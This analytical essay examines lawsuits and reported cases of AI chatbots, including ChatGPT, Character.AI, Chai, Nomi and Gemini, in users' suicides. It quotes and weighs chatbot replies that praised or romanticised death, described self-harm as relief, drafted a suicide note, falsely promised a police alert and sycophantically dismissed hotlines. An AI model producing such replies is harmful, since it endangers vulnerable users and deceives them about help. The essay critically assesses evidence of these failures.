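OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The table lists OpenAI's main points beside the allegations they address.

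| The family's allegation | OpenAI's position | Agreed, disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods | Adam broke a policy against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and he also found information elsewhere | Agreed: he discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Disputed: who bears responsibility. Unknown: how much he relied on other sources |
| ChatGPT kept the conversation going when he needed urgent help | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times | Agreed: the chats contain referrals. Disputed: whether they were adequate. Unknown: how many came in the final hours |
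| ChatGPT drew him away from his family | He told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people, who ignored him | Disputed: ChatGPT's influence. Unknown: what those people saw or understood |
| ChatGPT changed his thinking and caused his death | He had serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT | Agreed: he wrote of earlier suicidal thoughts. Disputed: the cause of his death |
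| OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged | It denies that ChatGPT caused the death | Disputed: the effect on Adam. Unknown: OpenAI's motive |

OpenAI's public objection is that the family quoted "selective portions" of the chats, not that the messages are fake. Its argument that Adam violated the terms of use also depends on the conversations being real. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the policy, which prohibits using ChatGPT "for suicide or self-harm", and Adam could have broken it only by having such conversations. Regardless of its legal merit, this argument doesn't help establish what ChatGPT wrote or what effect it had.

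The family's own evidence supports OpenAI's account of the referrals and of Adam's history of suicidal thoughts. His father, Matthew Raine, saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, particularly when Adam asked for specific information, according to a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted. The family's complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it much less plausible that his suicidal thoughts began with ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out that ChatGPT made them worse, or that it gave him practical help he had lacked during the years he survived them.

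Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Gizmodo reported that he was astonished by the suggestion that Adam had violated the terms by engaging with ChatGPT. Edelson's better point, in Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), is that OpenAI had not explained what ChatGPT wrote near the end, including its offer to help with a note. A hundred referrals over seven months don't rule out a complete failure on the last night.

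Matthew Raine (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ChatGPT had "radically shifted" his son Adam's "behavior and thinking in a matter of months". A father is well placed to notice such a change but less able to say what caused it, especially as Adam had hidden so much from his parents. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case in the coordinated California proceeding. New suits were still expected to join the proceeding that October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

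### How excerpts mislead

OpenAI is right that the complaint is selective. In one exchange, Adam asked a practical question about a method and ChatGPT gave him crisis resources, then answered the question after he offered an innocent explanation. The complaint quotes the dangerous answer at length but reduces the referral to five words in brackets. Elsewhere it mentions "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" without quoting any. Its opening pages also quote ChatGPT's reply to the technical question on the last night as if it were a full sentence, but a longer quotation later shows that the sentence continued with a condition.

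OpenAI's count of referrals is misleading in the opposite direction. The same exchange would presumably add one to the total of more than 100, even though the chatbot went on to give the information that the referral should have replaced. The total also doesn't show when each referral was made, so one in December, when Adam first wrote about suicide, counts the same as one on the night he died.

The family's counts need similar care. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated these figures, which don't show who raised the subject but can give the impression that ChatGPT kept doing so. Chatbots usually write longer messages than their users do, and the name of the American helpline, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, contains the word "suicide". Some of the mentions that the family counts against ChatGPT may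 be the same referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour.

The 377 flagged messages also include many that the filter scored low. Only 181 scored above 50% confidence, and 23 scored above 90%. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a single low score doesn't justify an alarm. It would be harder to dismiss the increase in flags, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

The timing of events can also be unclear. The summary at the front of the amended complaint dates ChatGPT's offer to help with the letter to five days before Adam's death. The detailed account dates it to the early hours of April 10, the day before he died, and Edelson later placed it within hours of the death. There may have been more than one offer, but a chat log with times on it would show when each was made. News summaries add other mistakes. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from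 family of Adam Raine* (2025) wrongly puts the death in 2024.

Context can change the meaning of a message without making it harmless. In the final exchange, ChatGPT referred to a date in August that Adam had given for his suicide. A reader who hadn't seen that line would assume ChatGPT had treated his death as imminent, but the line makes the replies look more like a failure to recognise that he might act sooner. A sensible person who knew about his four recent attempts would still have treated that night as an emergency.

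### Who controls the logs

Publishing the whole chat log would remedy selective quotation, but that is rarely possible. OpenAI gave the court Adam's transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. The company explained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it cited publicly. It could therefore publicly describe what the full transcripts show, but nobody outside the case could check that description. When PolitiFact looked into the case in December 2025, OpenAI pointed it to the same statement and the sealed transcripts.

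On December 17, 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted only part of the record to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. The family's willingness to open most of the record somewhat weakens the suspicion that they were hiding the context, although the part they want sealed could still matter.

Releasing a teenager's chats raises real privacy concerns, because they can contain his friends' secrets and his relatives' illnesses, and a dead person can't agree to their release. Requests for other evidence can be just as intrusive. In September 2025 OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of those who attended, which Edelson called "despicable". But a company that argues that other things in a person's life explain a death needs evidence of them.

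Adam's parents had his devices. Someone without access to the user's account needs a court order, which can come quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe, saying that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Her lawyers asked for early access to evidence in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), dated the day after the complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her legal team, but not to the public, by April 17, eight days after she sued.

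Courts have also been unwilling to let OpenAI choose which chats the other side sees. In a copyright dispute with news organisations and authors, OpenAI first proposed to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, then tried to hand over only those that matched search terms for the plaintiffs' works. Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the whole sample on January 5, 2026, National Law Review reported in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

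The reasoning in the federal copyright ruling applies fairly well to a wrongful death case, because if a company may select the chats it considers relevant, its opponents can't tell what it has left out. But the ruling doesn't bind a California state judge, and anonymised samples can't be used to trace one person's conversations.

A court order cannot recover a chat that no longer exists. Teenagers may delete conversations to hide them from a parent, and companies erase data on their own schedules. According to Ars Technica, the news organisations in the copyright case alleged that OpenAI would not share "the most basic information" about its deletion practices and that Microsoft had preserved the equivalent logs from its Copilot assistant. That dispute involved millions of conversations, so a sample might make up for some of the losses. But a family with only a few screenshots of a deleted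 chat may never be able to check the rest.

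## Encouragement of suicide and self-harm

People who read the same authentic chat log can disagree about whether the chatbot encouraged a suicide. Encouragement is output that urges, praises or romanticises a harmful act, even if the chatbot has no intention and the user dismisses what it says. Practical help with the act is assistance, a separate category, although the two often appear in the same conversation.

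Sympathy is easy to mistake for encouragement. If someone writes that every day hurts and the chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, it has accepted the person's feeling, as a good crisis counsellor would. If it adds that wanting to die therefore makes sense as a decision, it has started to approve of the act. A sycophantic model is likely to add such a remark, which can be as short as half a sentence.

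Role-play is harder to judge. A novelist may ask a chatbot to write a scene in which one character urges another to die, and the result is fiction even if the words are brutal. Calling it fiction is a defence only if the user and the character are different people. On companion apps, users often play themselves, under their own names and with their own troubles. If a user says that he himself wants to die, the chatbot is answering a real person even when it replies in character.

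A chatbot can also agree that life has no built-in meaning, as many happy people believe, without encouraging suicide or self-harm. Such agreement becomes encouragement when death is presented in the conversation as the solution, and the case for calling it encouragement is much stronger if the user has already mentioned suicide. The two most important facts about any message are therefore what the chatbot approved of and what the user had disclosed by then.

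The eight cases below test these distinctions.

| Case | Product and model | Date | Who has read chats, apart from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties | Chai, with a model built on GPT-J | Death reported March 2023 | His widow and a Belgian newspaper |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI, version unknown | Died February 2024 | His family, their lawyers and a newspaper reporter |
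| Texas boy, 17 | Character.AI, version unknown | Family sued December 2024 | His family and their lawyers |
| Nomi user, 46 | Nomi, version unknown | January 2025, no injury | The user and a magazine reporter |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Died July 2025 | His family, their lawyers and a television network |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Died autumn 2025 | His family's lawyers |
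| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini, allegedly 2.5 Pro | Died October 2025 | His father and the family's lawyers |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT, version unknown | Died April 2026 | His family's lawyers; Lebanese police examined his devices |

### Paradise, home and other invitations

The Belgian man was extremely anxious about climate change. He confided in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai, for six weeks before he died by suicide. His widow, who has kept his name private, gave the chat logs to the newspaper La Libre. By her account, he came to believe that he could offer his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and Eliza went along with the idea.

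The chatbot Eliza asked a man who had said he was considering suicide why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done it sooner. It also told him that the two of them would live together in paradise. The second statement was encouragement, even though it contained no instruction, because it made death attractive to him. The question alone could have been just clumsy, since counsellors do ask suicidal people what has kept them alive. Eliza's fictional persona doesn't make the statement any less encouraging, because the death under discussion was the man's own.

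Chai's founders acknowledged the case and added a helpline message beneath risky exchanges. When a Vice journalist tried the updated app, it still described suicide methods on request, with the helpline text displayed alongside its replies. One founder told Vice that the underlying open-source model wasn't to blame, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional and engaging. This suggests that the company had optimised for the quality that made Eliza persuasive.

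Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months on Character.AI, mostly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, who sued in October 2024, he became intensely attached to it and withdrew from other people. In their last exchange before his suicide, he promised to come home to the character, and it asked him to do so "as soon as possible". That message is the best known in the case, though it doesn't mention death.

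Sewell had told the character about his suicidal thoughts, and excerpts in The New York Times show that he had written about the two of them dying together and being free. Anyone who had read those messages would have worried about what "home" meant, though that line would be harmless between two adults writing a fantasy romance. The model may have just been continuing the romance, perhaps without the earlier disclosure in its input. Even so, Sewell may have understood the reply as an invitation to die. It seems fair to call the reply encouragement in its effect, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot urged suicide.

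The other messages conflict. In one exchange, the character told Sewell not to talk that way and wrote that it wouldn't let him hurt himself. That was discouragement, but the character wrote as a lover who couldn't bear to lose him, which may have deepened his attachment. His mother's complaint also quotes a reply that appears to dismiss his doubts about a plan. Unless the surrounding text changes its meaning, that reply is stronger evidence of encouragement than the famous last message.

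Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Sewell's death. It also told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them more explicit, which the app allowed users to do. The company was referring to sexual messages, but the editing feature makes every Character.AI log harder to interpret, because a reply the user rewrote can look the same as one the model produced unless the company's records mark the changes. Garcia's suit ended in a settlement in January 2026.

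### The Texas teenager

The 17-year-old in Texas survived. His mother found the chats on his phone and sued Character.AI in December 2024. Her complaint includes screenshots of them. The family says he is autistic, began harming himself after he started using the app, and became violent when they tried to limit his screen time.

According to the complaint, one character told him that it used to hurt itself when it was sad and that this had brought relief, though it didn't tell him to do the same. A teenager might post something similar about their own life on a support forum, and moderators would have to weigh honesty against the risk of imitation. The character had no real experience to share. The model made up a story in which self-harm brought relief, and telling it to an unhappy boy praised self-harm and therefore encouraged it.

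The messages about his parents are more ambiguous. When he complained about the limits on his phone, a character replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents, and added that it had no hope for his. The character brought up killing in response to a complaint about screen time, so it is hard to see what feeling of his it was acknowledging. For a teenager who was already fighting with his family, the reply made violence seem like an understandable next step. Defenders of the app could still call it sympathy in very bad taste, since it expressed understanding and did not tell him to do anything.

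Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit. It said it aimed to provide a space that was both engaging and safe, and that it was creating a different experience for teenagers, with a model less likely to produce sensitive material. The January 2026 settlements included cases from Texas.

### Character.AI's changes for minors

The company had started making changes before the Texas family sued. In October 2024, around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, it announced better detection of messages that broke its rules, including those about self-harm, and changes to the models that minors used. It also added reminders that characters aren't real people and notices for users who had been chatting for a long time.

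These measures didn't change the basic product. A 14-year-old could still have an open-ended relationship with a character, and safety still depended on the model or a filter handling each message well. A reminder that a character isn't real may do little for a user who already knows that and still loves the character.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The ban took effect on November 25. Until then, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the deadline approached. It also directed them to tools for making videos and stories, and promised to introduce age verification.

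The ban is probably the strongest safeguard that any company has adopted in these eight cases, because it doesn't depend on software detecting dangerous replies. However, the company still has to identify which users are children. A 15-year-old who passes for an adult still gets the adult product, and a teenager who loses a favourite character can look for a similar one on another app. The ban also doesn't help adults like the man in Belgium.

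### The man who was testing Nomi

A 46-year-old Minnesota man with a podcast about strange chatbot conversations had spent months talking to an AI girlfriend on Nomi, a companion app. He had steered their story to a point where she was dead and he might join her. In January 2025, the character told him to kill himself and suggested methods. When he wavered and asked for encouragement, it repeated the instruction.

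He was never in danger, and he gave screenshots to MIT Technology Review, which reported the case that February. Because he elicited the messages, they are evidence of a hazard. They are also the clearest test of the defence that the chatbot was only role-playing, since he had created the scenario and asked for the encouragement.

That defence would be stronger if Nomi could have detected that he was pretending. A man who really wanted to join a dead partner could have typed the same words, and people in a crisis do sometimes ask for permission or encouragement. The user then tried a second Nomi character without the elaborate story. It also told him to kill himself, and it later sent him further messages of support that he hadn't asked for. The fictional setup explains very little of the second character's output.

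Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, told the user that it didn't want to "censor" the character's language and thoughts. In its statement to the magazine, the company argued that blocking certain words or refusing every sensitive conversation would also have serious consequences. A lonely person who mentions suicide and gets a refusal may feel rejected again. But a chatbot can discuss suicide at length without telling anyone to do it, so the company's argument doesn't justify what these characters wrote.

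### Zane Shamblin and Austin Gordon

ChatGPT is not assigned a character such as a hero or lover, but it can take on a similar role over long use. Zane Shamblin had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died in July 2025. According to The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025), his parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT behaved more like a companion than an assistant and "reinforced his despair".

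Shamblin described his plans to ChatGPT throughout his last night. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't rushing and was "just ready", and it later sent a farewell that praised him. CNN read nearly 70 pages of chats from that night, along with excerpts from thousands more, and concluded that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him. This evidence is stronger than in cases where the public must rely on quotations chosen by lawyers.

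By any reasonable reading, these two replies encouraged Shamblin's suicide. Calling him ready endorsed his decision, and the farewell praised him for carrying it out. Shamblin wasn't dying and could still have changed his mind, so the replies can't be defended as keeping him company the way a hospice nurse sits with a dying patient. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* describes transcripts in several related suits as blurring empathy and encouragement, which may be true of many of the messages.

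His parents' lawsuit, filed in Los Angeles on November 6, 2025, was one of seven filed against OpenAI that day. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises their claim that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the seven suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. The case has since joined the coordinated California proceeding. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse the company and its chief executive of manslaughter. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings and that ChatGPT is trained to recognise distress and direct people to support.

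Austin Gordon's chats show how slowly such a relationship can form. Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023 for silly stories and questions such as the weight of an average rhinoceros, according to Cole's (2026) account in *Tell Everyone*, which draws on the court file and interviews with Gordon's former partner. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him too. By 2025 it answered "I love you too". They had nicknames for each other, and ChatGPT repeatedly called itself his digital father.

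After Gordon ended his relationship, ChatGPT told him that trying to get back together was a bad idea for now, but that he wasn't a bad person for wanting to. A sensible friend might have given the same advice. ChatGPT also promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. None of this encouraged suicide, and the promise was kind to someone with a broken heart. But it also offered unconditional approval, and ChatGPT kept expressing the same affection when the conversation turned to his death.

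Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that in his last weeks ChatGPT described death as a peaceful end and turned *Goodnight Moon*, a children's book he had loved, into a lullaby about dying. Her complaint, filed in January 2026, quotes years of conversations. Even if Gordon asked for the lullaby, the exception for fiction wouldn't cover it, because it was about him and he was thinking of suicide. If the complaint quotes the conversations fairly, the lullaby romanticised his death in a form that would have been especially hard for him to resist.

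OpenAI called Gordon's death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. Police found Gordon's body on November 2, 2025, less than three weeks after Sam Altman wrote publicly on October 14 that OpenAI had been able to mitigate serious mental health issues with ChatGPT. The explanation may be that the improvements were mainly in newer models, while paying users could still choose GPT-4o.

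### Jonathan Gavalas and the promise of arrival

By autumn 2025, Jonathan Gavalas believed that Google's Gemini was his sentient wife and that he was on a secret mission to free her from federal agents. The mission involved a plan for violence near Miami's airport, which he didn't carry out. He died by suicide on October 2. His father sued Google in March 2026, and the account of the chats comes mainly from that complaint.

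According to the complaint, Gavalas wrote that he was terrified of dying, and Gemini answered that he was choosing "to arrive" and that the two of them would be together afterwards. In most of the other cases, the chatbot approved of a wish the user had expressed, but here Gemini argued the user out of a fear that might have saved him. The story also gave death another name, which allowed Gemini to urge the act without mentioning suicide.

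Google described the conversations as part of a long fantasy role-play. It said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, but that AI models "are not perfect". The logs may well contain those referrals, but the complaint alleges that Gavalas once asked whether the conversations were role-play and that Gemini told him they weren't. If so, Google can't rely on a shared understanding that they were fiction. If Gavalas believed that federal agents were hunting his wife, he may also have taken the hotline referrals for part of the cover story.

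Gemini's promise resembles Eliza's paradise, the "home" in Sewell Setzer's last chat, and the Nomi girlfriend waiting after death. The similarity probably arises because the person's body is the obstacle in a romance with a being that has none, and lovers in fiction often reunite in death. A model that has learned from fiction is likely to produce that ending unless its training steers it away.

### Mathias Habib and death as freedom

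Mathias Habib was a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He died by suicide on April 22, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix list his family's suit among four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on October 14. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he was top of his class and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that ChatGPT, without being asked, led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

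The change reportedly came after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. According to Focal News, the family alleges that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and made "dark philosophical statements" to keep him engaged. His father counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life that goes well, in three sessions. The count is weak evidence against ChatGPT, since both words are about living well and any conversation about ancient ethics would contain them. Mathias also wrote on the back of one of his paintings that the "flourishing mind suffers" in the presence of man, which is a better sign of influence.

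Youm7's *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper's account of the complaint, reports that from January 2026 the conversations covered Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus, Schopenhauer and nihilism. Even if no message urged him to act, it is debatable whether the conversations amounted to encouragement.

The argument against treating these discussions as encouragement is that their subjects are ordinary. Camus opened *The Myth of Sisyphus* by calling suicide the one truly serious philosophical problem, then argued against suicide. Accounts of the Stoics routinely include Seneca's death. The line about the unexamined life, which the family's complaint cites against ChatGPT, comes from Socrates' speech at his trial, and teachers have quoted it to teenagers for generations. If discussing such ideas counts as encouragement whenever a reader later dies,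 any philosophy teacher could be guilty of it. On this view, ChatGPT's fault was what it failed to do once Mathias said he was suicidal, which is different from encouraging him.

The definition, however, doesn't require urging. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT called suicide "quiet and dignified", in Youm7's Arabic rendering, and described ancient figures such as Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". Those phrases present suicide as admirable. Unlike a book, which offers the same examples to every reader, ChatGPT gave them to one boy and adjusted each reply to what he had just written. A human tutor who did that late at night with a pupil who had talked about killing himself would find it hard to defend as a philosophy lesson.

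The second answer is more convincing for the period after Mathias disclosed his suicidal thoughts, which Focal News dates to late March. Before then, the conversation was bleak and perhaps unsuitable for a 15-year-old, but agreeing that life involves suffering isn't encouragement to end it. After the disclosure, any admiring description of suicide was encouragement, even without advice to act, so much depends on the date of the remark about Seneca. Mathias's age also matters, because his family alleges that OpenAI knew it, and the company had begun rolling out its age-prediction system that January. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a newer model presumably wrote the replies in late March.

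The complaint may also contain a message that did approve of the act. Youm7 reports that at about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life, and that about six minutes later it produced a phrase which the family translated as "this is true freedom". If that was the answer to his question, it was encouragement under any definition. But ChatGPT normally replies within seconds, so the gap suggests that other messages came in between. Stoic writers also used "freedom" to mean no longer fearing things one can't control. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment on these suits, which is reasonable here. The messages from those six minutes, in their original language, would show which sense of "freedom" was intended.

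## Practical help and failure to intervene in a suicidal crisis

A chatbot can give a user practical help with suicide, or fail to intervene, without ever encouraging it. Practical help includes giving factual answers about a method or drafting a suicide note, whatever the tone. Failure to intervene means continuing a conversation after clear signs of danger, such as the user describing a plan, without discouraging the act, referring the user to help or alerting anyone.

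Under a literal reading of the definition, a chatbot that mentions a hotline once has not failed to intervene. That standard is too lenient if the user ignores the number and spends the next three hours describing a plan. It makes more sense to assess whether the chatbot intervened at each new sign of danger.

### Why referrals and assistance appear together

ChatGPT can give someone a crisis number and later help with their suicide plan, possibly because it interprets the messages that prompt these replies quite differently. "I want to die" closely resembles the examples that taught it to refer people to a hotline, while a technical question half an hour later may look more like homework. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a request that appears ordinary by itself can mean something very different alongside earlier signs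 of distress.

A referral also changes very little about the conversation. The user can keep typing, and the chat contains no record of whether they called unless they mention it.

Even a good safeguard will probably fail someone who is in danger for months. If it handles 99% of dangerous messages properly, a person who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that failures are independent and equally likely throughout. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so later messages may well be more likely to get a bad reply.

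### Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking

Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old high school student in Georgia, used ChatGPT for homework and then for support as his depression worsened. He died by suicide on June 2, 2025, and his father, Cedric Lacey, sued OpenAI that November. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that GPT-4o drew him into an intense relationship over several weeks, then gave him explicit instructions for a suicide method, which he followed.

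If the log supports that account, ChatGPT assisted him, even if it also wrote that it hoped he would live. It is less clear what led to the instructions. *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*, published by Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents the family, describes the information as a response to "his questions about suicide". If Amaurie's questions were that open, ChatGPT had all the context it needed to refuse. But the complaint, as quoted in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025), alleges that ChatGPT "counseled him", which suggests more initiative than answering a question. The published excerpts are too short to show whether ChatGPT refused at first or volunteered anything.

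Joshua Enneking, 26, died by suicide in August 2025 after telling ChatGPT about his anxiety, his questions about his gender identity and his suicidal thoughts. His mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that GPT-4o agreed that suicide was the only way out and gave him practical information about obtaining and using a firearm. The case differs from others in its allegation about a promise of rescue.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT had told Joshua that if he gave details of an imminent plan, the chat would go to the police. On the day he died, he spent hours giving it such details, and nobody came. His family's lawyers call this a cry for help. That seems more likely than that he asked what triggers an alert in order to avoid one, since he allegedly went on to provide the very details ChatGPT had said would trigger it.

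OpenAI's policy supports part of this account, since the company wrote that same month that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. Any such promise was therefore false, though the policy doesn't prove that ChatGPT made one. Tech Justice Law calls it a lie, but a model can produce a plausible description of its maker's procedures without having any information about them. The effect on Joshua could have been the same whether or not it was a lie. A false promise of rescue is arguably worse than saying nothing, because a person who expects help has less reason to call anyone.

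OpenAI had human reviewers for threats to other people, so Tech Justice Law's claim that there was "no human review system" is overstated. The gap was in how OpenAI responded to users who threatened only themselves. OpenAI responded to both suits as it did to Zane Shamblin's, filed the same day, by calling the situation heartbreaking and saying it was reviewing the filings. Both cases joined the coordinated California proceeding in February 2026.

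### Alice Carrier and Sophie Rottenberg

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and gaming consoles. The following year she began asking it about suicide methods and what to do about her suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide in 2025, aged 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on June 11, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

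According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first directed Alice to crisis hotlines and emergency services, but later criticised her partner and urged her to keep talking to it. When she reported a suicide attempt, it again suggested a hotline. She replied that hotlines didn't help, and ChatGPT agreed.

This response was dangerously sycophantic. Some callers do have bad experiences with hotlines, and a good counsellor might say so, but would then look for someone else Alice could talk to. By only agreeing with her, ChatGPT dismissed the main form of help it had been offering. The complaint also quotes it as telling her, "Maybe this is just the end". If that referred to her life, it was encouragement, but the quotation is so short that it could have been about something else, such as her relationship.

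Kristie Carrier alleges that Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged a conversation for human review. An outsider could only infer the lack of flags from the lack of any response, but OpenAI's records should show whether the allegation is true. In Adam Raine's case, the systems allegedly flagged hundreds of messages, but the conversations still continued. OpenAI called Alice's death heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT she used was no longer available, but its published reply did not name the version.

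Her mother wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. That would prevent many harmful replies, but it would also cut people off just as they disclose what is wrong. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that she would first talk with a suicidal client about the suicidal thoughts. A chatbot required to end the conversation couldn't do that or persuade the person to call someone who can.

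Whiteside was commenting on the chats of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. The evidence in her case is much better than in the three lawsuits. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared a log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR, and NPR gave it to Whiteside to assess. Reiley campaigns for regulation, but she and her husband chose not to sue.

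Rottenberg had moved in with her parents the previous autumn. Her father, who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. None of them knew she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT. She had used a prompt popular on Reddit to instruct it to act as a therapist named Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that when she disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot called her brave and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and the 988 crisis line. It is not clear whether she ever called the line.

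ChatGPT refused her first two requests for a suicide note, but on the third it wrote the note she left for her parents. It gave this help even though a request for a suicide note is about as clear a warning as a user can give.

Otherwise ChatGPT did intervene, as the definition requires, but not very well. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it was in bullet points. Whiteside thought the replies addressed what Rottenberg asked for rather than the state she was in. A therapist would have asked what set off the thoughts that morning, and why she didn't want to tell anyone else.

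ChatGPT also had no way of telling anyone about Rottenberg. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that it wasn't bound by the mandatory reporting rules that apply to human therapists. Those rules didn't help Rottenberg, because her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her mother, Reiley, believes that without ChatGPT, Rottenberg's friends, therapist or parents would have learned more about her distress. That is plausible, but Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her condition and might have told nobody.

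OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses. The model version is unknown.

### Should a chatbot alert someone?

Rottenberg's case suggests that the company behind a chatbot should be able to alert a person outside the conversation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people disclose suicidal plans to a chatbot and to nobody who could help them.
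2. For many of these people, a suggestion to seek help isn't enough.
3. Contact with another person makes suicide less likely.
4. The company can identify them accurately and quickly enough for an alert to do more good than harm.
5. So the company should have a way to alert someone.

Rottenberg's secrecy fits the argument's premise, and RAND's survey suggests that she was not unusual, since most young people who took their troubles to a chatbot had told no one. The evidence that referrals aren't enough is weaker. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person. But people saved by a referral rarely appear in lawsuits or news stories, so these cases can't show how often referrals succeed.

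Hardly anyone disputes that human contact protects people, and OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protective factors. But the benefits of confiding in a friend one has chosen don't prove that sending a parent an alarming text message will help.

The hardest premise to defend is that the company can identify the right people. If a detector caught 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of everyone else, most of its alerts would still be mistaken. With 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 0.15% show such signs, it would correctly flag about 1.6 million people a week and wrongly flag about 6 million, making nearly four in five alerts false. Human reviewers could remove many of the errors, but spending ten minutes on each of the 1.6 million correct flags alone would take about 6,750 full-time staff. Any workable system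 must therefore cover only the most urgent cases, or people who have signed up, and will miss others.

Whether false alarms matter depends on who receives them. Most families would forgive an unnecessary message about a gloomy poem, but a family that has already received five may not respond to the sixth.

OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Even if a company withholds the transcript, an alert reveals that someone has talked about suicide, which is among the most private facts about them. If a teenager's distress comes from something at home, the alert could go to the person they fear.

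A police visit can go badly even when the alarm is correct. Officers may arrive with almost no information and frighten a person who is already in crisis. If there is a weapon in the house, the visit could end in violence. This is a strong objection to calling the police by default, but a much weaker objection to messaging a friend.

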